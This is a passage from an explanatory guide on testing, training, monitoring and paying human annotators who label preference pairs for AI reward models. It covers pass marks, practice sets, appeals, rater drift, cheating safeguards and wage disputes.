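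Less reliable practice answers may make training less effective. In a follow-up study, *Self-Crowdsourcing Training for Relation Extraction*, Abad, Nabi and Moschitti (2017) replaced expert-checked practice sentences with ones that an automatic classifier had labelled with high confidence, and showed the easier ones first. On 100 sentences, their workers were 82% accurate, compared with 91% under gated instruction. Wrong practice answers could explain the difference, but so could the lack of expert gold questions for screening, and with 100 sentences, part of it may be chance.

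An error in a practice question is worse than an error in a scored one. A good candidate loses one point when the scored key is wrong, but an annotator who learns from a wrong practice answer with a confident explanation can go on to mislabel every production pair of that kind.

Feedback can also continue after practice ends. Hettiachchi and colleagues had workers draw boxes around faces in photographs and tried five ways to improve the boxes, including extra pay for photographs with more faces. Only visible gold questions, which tell workers at once how well they did, improved quality. Using them both at the start and regularly during the task worked better than doing either alone, and warnings and bonuses tied to the results helped further. The best version improved accuracy by 7.5% over no visible gold questions. Some of this improvement may come from effort rather than learning, because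 workers who keep seeing their results know that someone is checking.

### The mix of answers

People also learn unintended lessons from practice questions. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) had 255 workers judge whether products matched searches. A phone case, for instance, does not match a search for "iphone". Workers trained on 20 results, with an explanation after each mistake, and got five more training questions for every 20 results they judged. The researchers split the workers into five groups and varied the share of training questions whose answer was "not matching" from 8% to 84%. In the real test, 83% of the results were "not matching".

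The group trained on 8% non-matching results recognised 70% of the results that didn't match, and the group trained on 84% recognised 83%. The researchers think this is because workers learn which answer is common and lean towards it. If that were all, the second group should also have wrongly rejected many more good results. Judging from the published averages, it did so only slightly more often, about 37% of the time compared with 34%. Workers may instead have got better at recognising the kind of answer they had practised most. Between 17 and 37 people passed the training in each group, so either explanation is possible.

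Individual workers were most accurate, at 79%, when the training mix resembled the real one, but always answering "not matching" would have scored 83%. When the researchers combined workers' answers by majority vote, the group trained on a nearly even mix was most accurate, at 88%, compared with 85% for the group whose training mix matched the test.

Le and colleagues recommend an even spread of answers, which is good advice for preference pairs too. If the shorter response wins in eight of ten practice pairs, Ana may swap "longer is better" for "shorter is better" and never learn rule 1. The team may have good reason to include many pairs about brevity, since she gets those wrong, but it should include as many in which the user needs the fuller response.

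### Understanding, memory and guessing what the team likes

Suppose three candidates start with Ana's habit and all choose the wrong response for the wedding reply. After reading the explanation, the first remembers only that the answer was A. The second decides that this team likes short answers. The third understands that the user asked for one line. If the team shows them the wedding pair again, all three will get it right.

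New pairs under the same rule show whether an annotator has learned the rule or is only picking the shorter response, provided the rule favours the shorter response in some pairs and the longer one in others. The used-car prompt asked for one thing to check, so the shorter response wins. A prompt for the opposite case might be "Explain step by step how to replace a bicycle tube." One response is "Take off the wheel, swap the tube and put the wheel back." The other gives eight clear steps, so Rule 1 favours it.

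| What the candidate learned | Wedding reply again | Used car (shorter is right) | Bicycle tube (longer is right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | wrong | wrong | right |
| The answer to one pair | right | wrong | right |
| "The team likes short answers" | right | right | wrong |
| Rule 1 | right | right | right |

A candidate who is guessing at the team's taste would pass a test made up only of pairs like the used-car one, then mislabel every request for detail. Candidates could get one pair of each kind right by luck, so three of each would be better, especially if candidates also have to name the deciding rule.

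The new pairs should also look different from the practice pairs. If a practice pair compares one-line replies to a wedding invitation, a new pair comparing one-line replies to a party invitation mostly tests memory.

If annotators' role is to extend the developer's judgement, being able to guess what the team likes will help them with pairs the rubric doesn't cover. Guessing becomes a problem when they use it in place of a rule that does cover the pair.

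### Separate questions for practice and scoring

Explaining the answers to calibration questions teaches candidates the rubric, but those questions can then no longer measure how accurately they apply it. Suppose a candidate with 70% accuracy fails a 30-question test with a pass mark of 23, reads the explanations and retakes the test. If she remembers the answers to 15 of the pairs and judges the other 15 no better than before, she has a 95% chance of passing. On 30 new pairs, at the same 70% accuracy, her chance would be 28%.

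Withholding the explanations would keep the questions usable, but annotators who misunderstood a rule would start work, or leave, without finding out. It is better to have two sets of questions, one for practice with explanations and one for scoring without them.

The easiest way to match the sets is to write pairs two at a time, with the same deciding rule, the same kind of trap and the same difficulty band in the pilot. The team then tosses a coin to decide which of the two goes into practice. Otherwise, the writers will tend to put the clearest pairs in the practice set, because they are the easiest to explain, and leave the doubtful ones for scoring. A pilot of 40 people is too small to justify finer bands than clear, moderate and hard, since the share who get a question right can easily be off by 15 percentage points.

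The practice set can be much smaller than the scored one. The 30-pair set described earlier has ten kinds of trap, so ten practice pairs would cover each once. At three minutes a pair, that adds half an hour, plus reading time. The shorter response should be correct in five of the ten. Pilot participants should do the practice first, as real candidates will. Otherwise the scored questions will seem harder than they are, and the team may set the pass mark too low.

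There is a reasonable case for rewarding improvement as well. Rubrics change during a project, and a candidate who goes from 18 out of 30 to 26 after practice has shown that she can learn a rule from an explanation. A candidate who scored 26 both times may have learned nothing, though she had less left to learn. The two will probably do equally good work at first, but the one who improved may cope better when the rules change.

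Measuring one person's improvement is hard. At 80% accuracy, the standard deviation is 7.3 points for one 30-question score and about 10.3 for the difference between two, so the 95% margin on that difference is 20 points, or six questions. Low scorers will also seem to improve if they were only unlucky the first time. If everyone has 80% accuracy, the people who score 21 or less on one set will average 24 on the next without learning anything.

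The score after practice should decide admission. Improvement is more useful for deciding what to do with annotators just below the pass mark. Someone who started far lower and nearly passed is a good candidate for another round of practice and a fresh scored set.

Average scores vary much less than individual scores, so a team can test whether its practice set works. It would give all candidates the same ten practice pairs, show the explanations to a randomly chosen half of the candidates, and compare the two halves' average scores on the scored set. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points, 63 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement. Because the halves would differ only in whether they saw the explanations, this test would avoid the problem with Mitra's and Liu's results. The candidates who saw no explanations should get them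 afterwards, with another chance to pass.

### When capable candidates miss the same question

A candidate may answer a calibration question wrong because the rubric contains a bad or vague rule. If a team blames the candidate for every wrong answer, it will teach people to follow bad rules or reject them for reading vague ones differently.

Google looked for faults in its labeling guidelines before testing most of its labelers. *The Medical Scribe* (Shafran, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a project in which labelers marked symptoms, conditions and medications in conversations between doctors and patients. A few experienced labelers first worked through three to five conversations and met to resolve their differences. If the differences were large, they repeated the process. The team then finalized the guidelines and tested the other labelers against the agreed answers. Those who scored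 well below average got more training before they started.

Some of the new rules settled cases where two labels were both correct. For example, "90 day sample" could mean the quantity of a drug or the duration of the treatment, so the guidelines told labelers to use whichever label came first in a fixed list, which put quantity before duration. Training on the old rules could not have made labelers agree on that phrase, except by luck.

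A few experts won't find every problem, so the team should also examine the answers of candidates who did well on the other questions. If each of 20 such candidates has a 95% chance of getting a question right, the chance that five or more miss it is only about 0.3%. Five misses are therefore a good reason to review a question. In a test of 30 sound questions, this rule would wrongly flag at least one question about once in every 13 tests.

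In one example, candidates compare two responses to the prompt "My flight leaves at 6 a.m. What time should I be at the airport?" Response A is "Aim for 4 a.m." Response B is "Aim for 4 a.m., but check when your airline's bag drop opens, because some aren't open that early." The answer key marks A as correct under rule 4, "be no longer than needed". Twelve of 20 capable candidates choose B and explain that a traveller with a suitcase needs to know about the bag drop.

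The team should first give the pair to two or three experts who haven't seen the answer key, ask for their reasons, and use their responses to decide what to do next.

| What the review finds | Where the fault probably lies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The experts also reject the key's answer, and can point to a fault or a rule | The key | Correct it and rescore everyone |
| The experts split, and both sides can quote the same rule | The rubric | Rewrite the rule and stop scoring the pair |
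| The experts support the key, and the candidates share one wrong reading | The teaching | Keep the pair and add practice on that rule |
| The experts support the key, and the candidates overlooked a small detail | The pair, or the time allowed | Simplify the pair or allow more time |

The experts split on the airport pair because Rule 4 doesn't define "needed". Some take it to mean needed to answer the question, and others take it to mean needed to catch the flight. The team might rewrite the rule as "Leave out anything the user doesn't need in order to act on the answer." The bag-drop advice would then no longer count against B, but the new rule doesn't make A wrong, so the team should remove the pair from the scored set.

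A question can be sound even if many candidates miss it. Plenty of capable people believe that summer comes when the Earth is closer to the sun, but the answer key for the seasons pair is still right. A developer may also want a rule that most people wouldn't think of, like the ban in Liu and colleagues' study on inferring where someone lives. If the rule is clear and deliberate, the team should teach it better. Candidates' reactions to the explanation can help show whether a rule is clear. Those who misread a clear rule usually see their mistake and get the next pair right, while those given a vague rule tend to argue, often with good reason.

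It helps to give candidates a place to raise questions and objections. The survey by Hettiachchi and colleagues describes a proposal that lets workers ask questions about the instructions and edit them. A comment box under each practice explanation would serve the same purpose, and a candidate's objection may reveal a fault that a count of wrong answers can't explain.

After any change to the key or the rubric, the team should rescore everyone who has already taken the test. An annotator who failed by one point for choosing B on the airport pair had applied the rule as reasonably as the people who wrote it.

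## Running the test from application to production

A team with a practice set, a scored set and a pass mark still needs rules for candidates who miss the mark by one point, annotators who return after a month away, and scores that may come from someone else taking the test. Most of these rules depend on how much each stage costs and whom it removes.

### One hundred applicants

The example makes these assumptions:

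- Annotators earn $20 an hour and experts $60, including for time spent on the test.
- A pair takes three minutes, so a label costs $1.
- Ten of the 100 applicants leave after reading the rubric.
- After the practice pairs, half of the other 90 are strong (90% accurate) and half are weak (70% accurate).
- One in ten strong candidates who pass will later pay attention to only half the pairs and guess on the rest, which lowers their accuracy to 70%.

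All 100 applicants spend half an hour reading the rubric. The 90 who stay do ten practice pairs, seeing the answer and the deciding rule after each, and then 30 scored pairs without feedback. The pass mark is 25, the figure from the Angoff example. About 93% of strong candidates and 8% of weak ones reach it, so 42 strong candidates and three weak ones pass.

Another 12 candidates score 23 or 24. About nine of them are weak, because weak candidates get these scores three times as often as strong ones. A reviewer therefore spends 15 minutes on each candidate, checking whether they lost a point because of a doubtful key and which rules they misread. The candidate then judges 15 new pairs and must get 13 right. About 82% of strong candidates and 13% of weak ones do, so roughly four of the 12 pass. That brings the total to 49, of whom about 44 are strong.

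These 49 people start on probation with 100 production pairs each, and the team holds back their labels. Sixty of the pairs differ for each annotator, and the other 40 are unmarked pairs that everyone gets. Two experts judge those 40 independently, discuss them, and score only the pairs on which they agree and cite the same rule, perhaps 30. Settling the 40 shared pairs takes the two experts six hours in total and costs $360, while checking 40 different pairs for each of the 49 people would take 98 hours and cost $5,880.

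By now nine of the 49 annotators are working at 70% accuracy. Five are weak candidates who passed, and four are strong ones who have stopped paying attention. Since most of the group is strong, a lower pass mark of 23 out of 30 makes sense if a wrong label does three times as much harm as a right one does good. About 42 people stay, including three who are working at 70% accuracy.

| Stage | People | Time each | Annotators' pay | Experts' pay |
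|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rubric | 100 | 30 minutes | $1,000 | |
| Ten practice pairs with explanations | 90 | 45 minutes | $1,350 | |
| 30 scored pairs | 90 | 90 minutes | $2,700 | |
| Review of borderline candidates | 12 | 45 minutes | $180 | $180 |
| Probation | 49 | 5 hours | $4,900 | $360 |
| **Total** | | | **$10,130** | **$540** |

The process takes 506.5 hours of annotators' time and 9 hours of experts' time. The total cost is the sum of each figure multiplied by its hourly rate, which comes to $10,670 at the rates used here. The 42 people who stay also produce 2,520 usable labels on their own probation pairs. At $1 a label, these reduce the net cost to $8,150, or about $194 per retained annotator.

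Building the set is a separate cost. If a team drafts 60 pairs to end up with 40, spends 20 minutes writing each draft, and has three experts judge each one for five minutes, the work takes 35 hours and costs $2,100. A pilot in which 40 people each work for three and a half hours adds $2,800.

Leaving out the scored set would cost more, because all 90 candidates would go on probation. Their pay would come to $9,000, compared with $7,960 for the scored set, the review and a smaller probation group. About 54 people would stay, 14 of them working at 70%. Leaving out probation would cost less, but nine of the 49 people in production would be working at 70%, instead of three of 42.

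The team then monitors the 42 annotators in production with hidden gold questions. The example settings in *Quality Control Features*, a page in the manual for the annotation tool Potato, insert one gold question every 20 items and flag annotators who score below 70% on the first ten. At three minutes a pair, an annotator takes ten hours to reach the tenth gold question. An annotator with 90% accuracy then has about a 1% chance of being flagged, but one with 70% accuracy has only a 35% chance. A team that wants to catch annotators with 70% accuracy should keep scoring gold questions after the tenth, or use Wald's running total.

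### Retakes

Let q be a candidate's chance of passing on any one attempt. The chance of failing once is 1 − q. If every attempt uses fresh questions and the candidate learns nothing in between, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − q)ᵏ. The chance of passing at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With a pass mark of 25 out of 30, this gives:

| True accuracy | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
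|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8% | 15% | 21% | 33% | 55% |
| 80% | 43% | 67% | 81% | 94% | over 99% |
| 90% | 93% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Each extra attempt raises a 70% candidate's chance of passing, while strong candidates hardly need a third. With unlimited attempts, the test selects for persistence, because everyone who keeps trying eventually passes. A 70% candidate takes about 13 attempts on average.

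Whether even one retake is worthwhile depends on what candidates learn before it. In the example, 41 people fail, and nearly all of them are weak. If they all repeat the practice and scored stages on new pairs but learn nothing, the team spends $1,845 to admit about three more weak annotators and one strong one. If the second round of practice raises a third of the weak candidates to 90% accuracy, the same spending admits about 13 strong annotators and two weak ones. That is $123 per person admitted, close to the $110 the first round costs before probation.

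A sensible rule is to allow one retake, with fresh questions, after more practice on the rules the candidate missed. The team should compare the probation scores of people who passed on the retake with those of people who passed the first time. If the retake group does much worse, candidates probably aren't learning enough from the extra practice, and retakes mostly give them another chance to pass by luck.

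### Appeals against the key

A strong candidate averages 27 out of 30, only two points above the pass mark, so two errors in the answer key are enough to put a typical result in doubt. Candidates need a way to dispute their results, but showing them the scored pairs they got wrong would give away the answers.

One solution is to collect objections during the test. Each scored pair has an optional comment box where the candidate can write, for example, "Rule 4 doesn't say whether travel advice counts as needed" before knowing which answer is in the key. After the test, the team tells candidates which rules they lost points on but not which pairs. Someone who didn't write the key then reads the comments on missed pairs from every candidate who failed by three points or fewer. At five minutes a comment, this adds little to the cost.

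If an objection succeeds, the correction should apply to everyone who took the test. People who object are likely to be more confident or more fluent in the test's language, so correcting only their scores would add another unintended filter.

Appeals also matter after admission, when an annotator may lose income because of a few gold questions. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that the terms of Outlier, a platform that Scale AI runs, allow it to delay pay during an investigation and to close an account immediately, without notice, for any reason. A team that removes annotators this way loses the chance to hear from them that a gold question was wrong. Briefly pausing an annotator's new work, while paying for completed work, protects the data just as well.

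### Other languages, specialisms and rubrics

Translating the set can change the right answers. A 50-word limit on a summary is easier to meet in Finnish than in English, because Finnish often needs one word where English needs several. A response that sounds friendly in one language may sound disrespectful in another. Native speakers should write or adapt the pairs and recheck the answer key. The team should then run a new pilot before reusing the pass mark.

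Specialists also need their own set, because a medical degree doesn't show that a cardiologist has learned the rubric. A reasonable split is 15 general pairs, to test whether the candidate understands the rubric, and 15 cardiology pairs, to test whether they notice errors that other annotators would miss. The team should score the halves separately so that a high score in cardiology doesn't make up for misunderstanding the rubric.

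Costs vary widely between these groups. Infobae, reporting on research by Julián Posada of Yale University, gives Outlier's advertised maximum rates as $180 an hour for doctors in the United States, $12.50 for Swahili work in Tanzania and $7.50 for Tagalog work in the Philippines. At those rates, the 2.75 hours from reading the rubric to finishing the scored set cost $495 for a doctor, about $34 for a Swahili speaker and about $21 for a Tagalog speaker. A three-hour pilot with 40 doctors would cost $21,600. For doctors, setting the pass mark by expert judgement and relying more on probation may be better than running a full pilot.

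A change to the rubric makes part of the answer key out of date. Suppose the developer moves "be true" above "follow the instruction". Most of the 30 answers stay the same, but the answer may flip for any pair in which the response that follows the instruction contains a false statement. The team should check every pair, including the hidden gold questions, against the new rules before they take effect. Otherwise, annotators who read the update will seem to get worse.

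Existing annotators don't need to repeat the whole test. They can take a check of eight new edge cases on the changed rule, with seven right answers required. About 98% of people who know the rule would pass, compared with under 1% of those who get only 40% of such pairs right. For 42 annotators, the check takes 24 minutes each and costs $336 in total. New applicants take the full revised set. The team should record the rubric version with each label, because labels that were correct under the old order may teach the reward model that order instead of the new one.

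### How long calibration lasts

Essay-scoring programmes often make raters pass a short calibration test before every shift. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test*, a 2019 Educational Testing Service report, tested whether raters need to calibrate so often. In the study, 46 experienced raters each scored up to 630 essays from one of two types of essay question. The influence of the first day's calibration lasted through at least three scoring days, and the report concluded that calibrating less often than daily was unlikely to make scoring less accurate.

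The effect seems to last at least three days, but the study doesn't show when it wears off. The participants also already knew the job. A new annotator who has just learned that a request for a one-line answer matters more than a warm tone may forget it sooner. The essays in the study may not have had the same spread of scores as real ones, and accuracy seemed to depend partly on the type of question. Preference annotators see far more variety than the study included.

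Time away from the work appears to hurt accuracy more. In *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) modelled the accuracy of GRE raters and found that, in real scoring, raters were less accurate after more days between sessions. They relate this to how people retain knowledge and skills. Forgetting is a plausible explanation, but raters who take long breaks may also differ in other ways, such as how much they care about the job.

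Together, the two studies suggest retesting people after an absence rather than every morning. An annotator who works most days can rely on the first calibration and the hidden gold questions. Someone who has been away for a week could do ten new practice pairs with explanations, which costs about $15 at the example's rates, and someone who has been away for a month could also take a fresh scored set. These thresholds are a judgement, since neither study includes a forgetting curve for preference annotators. A team can check them by comparing people's gold scores before and after breaks.

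Annotators can also drift without taking a break, and detecting this in one person is slow. An annotator who labels 400 pairs a week, 5% of them gold questions, gives 20 gold answers a week. The team needs about 70 gold answers, or three and a half weeks' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% accuracy with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 42 annotators, about two would set off a false alarm in each such period, so someone should read the missed pairs before the team decides what to do about a low score.

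Drift across the whole group shows up much faster. The 42 annotators give 840 gold answers a week, so chance moves their average by only about one percentage point, and a fall of three points in a week deserves attention. The annotators may have become less accurate, but it's also possible that the new gold questions are harder than the old ones, or that a new version of the language model writes pairs of responses that are closer in quality. Keeping some gold questions of known difficulty throughout helps separate these causes.

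When a team gives annotators their old pairs again, the choice of pairs can also create apparent drift. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, explain that programmes often choose essays for rescoring by their first score, and that analysing those essays as a random sample can make steady scoring look stricter or more lenient.

The same thing can happen with preference pairs. Suppose an annotator picks the longer response in 70 of 100 pairs. When she judges the same pairs again, she changes her mind on 20 of them, ten in each direction, so she still picks the longer response 70 times and has not drifted. Now suppose the team instead repeats 50 pairs on which she first chose the longer response and 50 on which she chose the shorter one. On average, she will choose the longer response on about 43 of the first 50 and 17 of the second 50, so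 her share of longer choices seems to have risen from 50% to 60%. Weighting the two groups by their shares of her original choices, 70% and 30%, brings the figure back to 70%.

### When the score belongs to someone or something else

All the calculations so far assume that the candidate produced the answers themselves and hadn't seen the questions before. Both assumptions become less likely to hold as a test becomes more valuable. Questions that stay in use become known, people share accounts, and a candidate can get help from an AI model.

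Suppose 30 questions have leaked and a weak candidate has learned the answers. If the team always uses the same 30, she will pass. If it draws each test from a pool of 300, she will know three of her 30 questions on average, and her chance of passing rises only from 8% to about 14%. At the earlier rates, writing and settling 300 pairs costs about $15,750 before any pilot, so a small project may have to build the pool gradually. It can add the shared probation pairs from each intake, about 30 of which experts have already settled.

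Letting annotators build the pool themselves is riskier. Potato can turn an ordinary item into a gold question once three annotators have given it the same answer. If those three are Ana, Ben and Chloe, the answer key will reflect their preference for long answers. The manual excludes AI annotators from the count because tools that rely on the same reference data make the same mistakes. Human annotators with a shared habit create the same problem, so an expert should confirm each answer and the reason for it before the item becomes a gold question.

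The team should also watch for sudden changes in the share of candidates who get a pair right. If 55% of newcomers got a hard pair right in the pilot and 85% of recent candidates do, its answer has probably leaked, unless the practice material has improved. Either way, the pair no longer separates candidates as it did, and the team should retire it or re-estimate its difficulty.

AI assistance is harder to deal with because a larger pool doesn't help. GPT-4, with a few general rules in its instructions, was accurate enough on LLMBar in 2023 that it would average 27 out of 30 on a set with 19 ordinary pairs and 11 adversarial ones, comfortably above the pass mark. Current models should do better. So a high score from a candidate working alone at home doesn't prove that the candidate can apply the rubric, because a model or another person may have supplied the answers.

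The Community Alignment programme removed some people who seemed to be using AI for their written feedback, though the reported total doesn't show how many. An annotator who uses AI throughout production may still produce fairly accurate labels, but the developer is then paying for human judgement while training its reward model on another model's preferences, including that model's consistent mistakes.

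Detection software gives only weak evidence of AI use. A choice between two responses leaves no text to examine. When annotators also write a reason, Potato can record signs such as pasted text or implausibly fast typing. Its manual warns against rejecting anyone automatically, because dictation, assistive technology and mobile keyboards can produce the same signs. In a hypothetical case where nine of the 90 candidates use AI, a detector that flags 80% of them and 5% of the others would flag about 11 people, including about four who did not use AI.

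Comparing test and probation scores is more useful because it measures the quality of the work. A candidate who is 90% accurate will rarely score five or more points lower on the second of two 30-question sets, though about one in 49 such candidates will by chance. If a candidate who is 60% accurate had someone else take the test, their score might fall from 28 to 18. Probation pairs may be harder than test pairs, so the team should compare each person's fall with the average. A large fall can also mean that the annotator has stopped trying, and an annotator who relies on AI in both stages may show no fall.

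The most direct defence is to supervise the scored set. With one staff member paid $60 an hour to watch ten candidates at a time, nine 90-minute sessions cost $810, which adds about 8% to the cost of the example. Candidates have less choice about when they take the test, and supervising it doesn't show how they work afterwards. A short supervised session during production can help with the second problem, especially when someone's gold scores vary a lot from day to day.

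Identity checks and monitoring software can go further than workers or the law will accept. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed complaints against Scale AI with regulators in four European Union countries. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports claims that up to 19 trackers recorded Outlier workers' activity, including keystrokes and mouse movements, and that repeated identity and face checks broke European rules on biometric data. Scale called the claims unfounded. According to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company said it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud, and that workers must consent to its practices. A supervised 90-minute session that candidates know about in advance seems much less intrusive than constant recording.

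### Pay for tests and training

In the example, everyone is paid for reading the rubric, practising and taking the scored set, even if they fail. Lawsuits against companies that supply annotators allege that the companies often don't pay for this kind of time.

In May 2025 a California annotator, Dominique DonJuan Cavalier II, sued Surge AI, which hires people to improve chatbot responses. The Los Angeles Times article *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025) describes his claims that the company misclassified annotators as independent contractors, required unpaid training, and set near-impossible time limits that reduced their pay. Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* adds that the complaint covers the testing contractors must complete before starting a project. Surge did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.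 These claims are allegations, not court findings.

Scale AI is closer to resolving a similar dispute. Steve McKinney, who worked for Outlier, sued in December 2024. The complaint alleged that the company attracted workers with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then automatically cut or refused pay for projects that ran over a time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Scale and the other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, but they deny breaking the law and maintain that the workers were independent contractors. Infobae reports that the court gave preliminary approval but that the judge had not ruled on final approval by 17 November 2026. The settlement covers people who worked while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, according to *Scale AI Pays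 $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by the employment law firm King & Siegel.

Neither a settlement nor the end of a government investigation establishes whether the allegations were true. The US Department of Labor closed its investigation into Scale's compliance with federal pay law in May 2025, and the company said it was pleased, according to Verdict's *US Labor Department ends fair pay probe into Scale AI*. Another former worker filed a wage suit against the company on the same day, Gazetteer SF reported.

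Job advertisements are more direct evidence about onboarding. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes British advertisements in which Outlier warned that "lower rates may apply" to work such as initial project onboarding, and adds that the lower rate may be zero. In its reply to the privacy complaints, Scale said that contributors know their pay rates before accepting tasks and that the rates reflect skills, project details and location. That answers a charge of hiding the rates but doesn't address how low they can be.

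Sociologist Milagros Miceli disputes the argument that training can go unpaid because it gives people a qualification they can use elsewhere. She told AlgorithmWatch that the skills are mostly useless outside the project. This seems right for much of a calibration set. An annotator who learns that this developer ranks brevity fourth gains little from knowing it if the next client ranks brevity first. The developer gets most of the benefit, so it has good reason to pay for the training.

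Not paying candidates for the first three stages of the example would save $5,050, or $120 for each annotator who stays. That is the price of 120 labels, about six hours of work. It may also harm the test, because people who can't afford nearly three hours of unpaid work will drop out, whatever their ability. Docking pay for slow answers would be worse, because it would teach candidates to hurry during a test meant to show how they judge with care.

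Paying everyone attracts some people who only want the fee. To limit this, the team can begin the scored set with its eight clear pairs and stop anyone who gets fewer than six right. Someone who guesses has a 14% chance of continuing, while someone who gets each pair right 95% of the time has a 99% chance. People who are stopped at this point earn $8 for 24 minutes instead of $30 for the full 90.

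Paying applicants to take tests costs much more per person accepted when few applicants get in. bianet reports that Mercor, another company that recruits people for AI developers, claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, who first face a video interview with an AI avatar. If a company with that acceptance rate put every applicant through the first three stages of the example at $20 an hour, it would spend $2,750 to $5,500 for each person it accepted. If it didn't pay, applicants would do 138 to 275 hours of unpaid work for each person accepted. A company that selective needs a short first filter and should keep the long test for people with a realistic chance of getting work.
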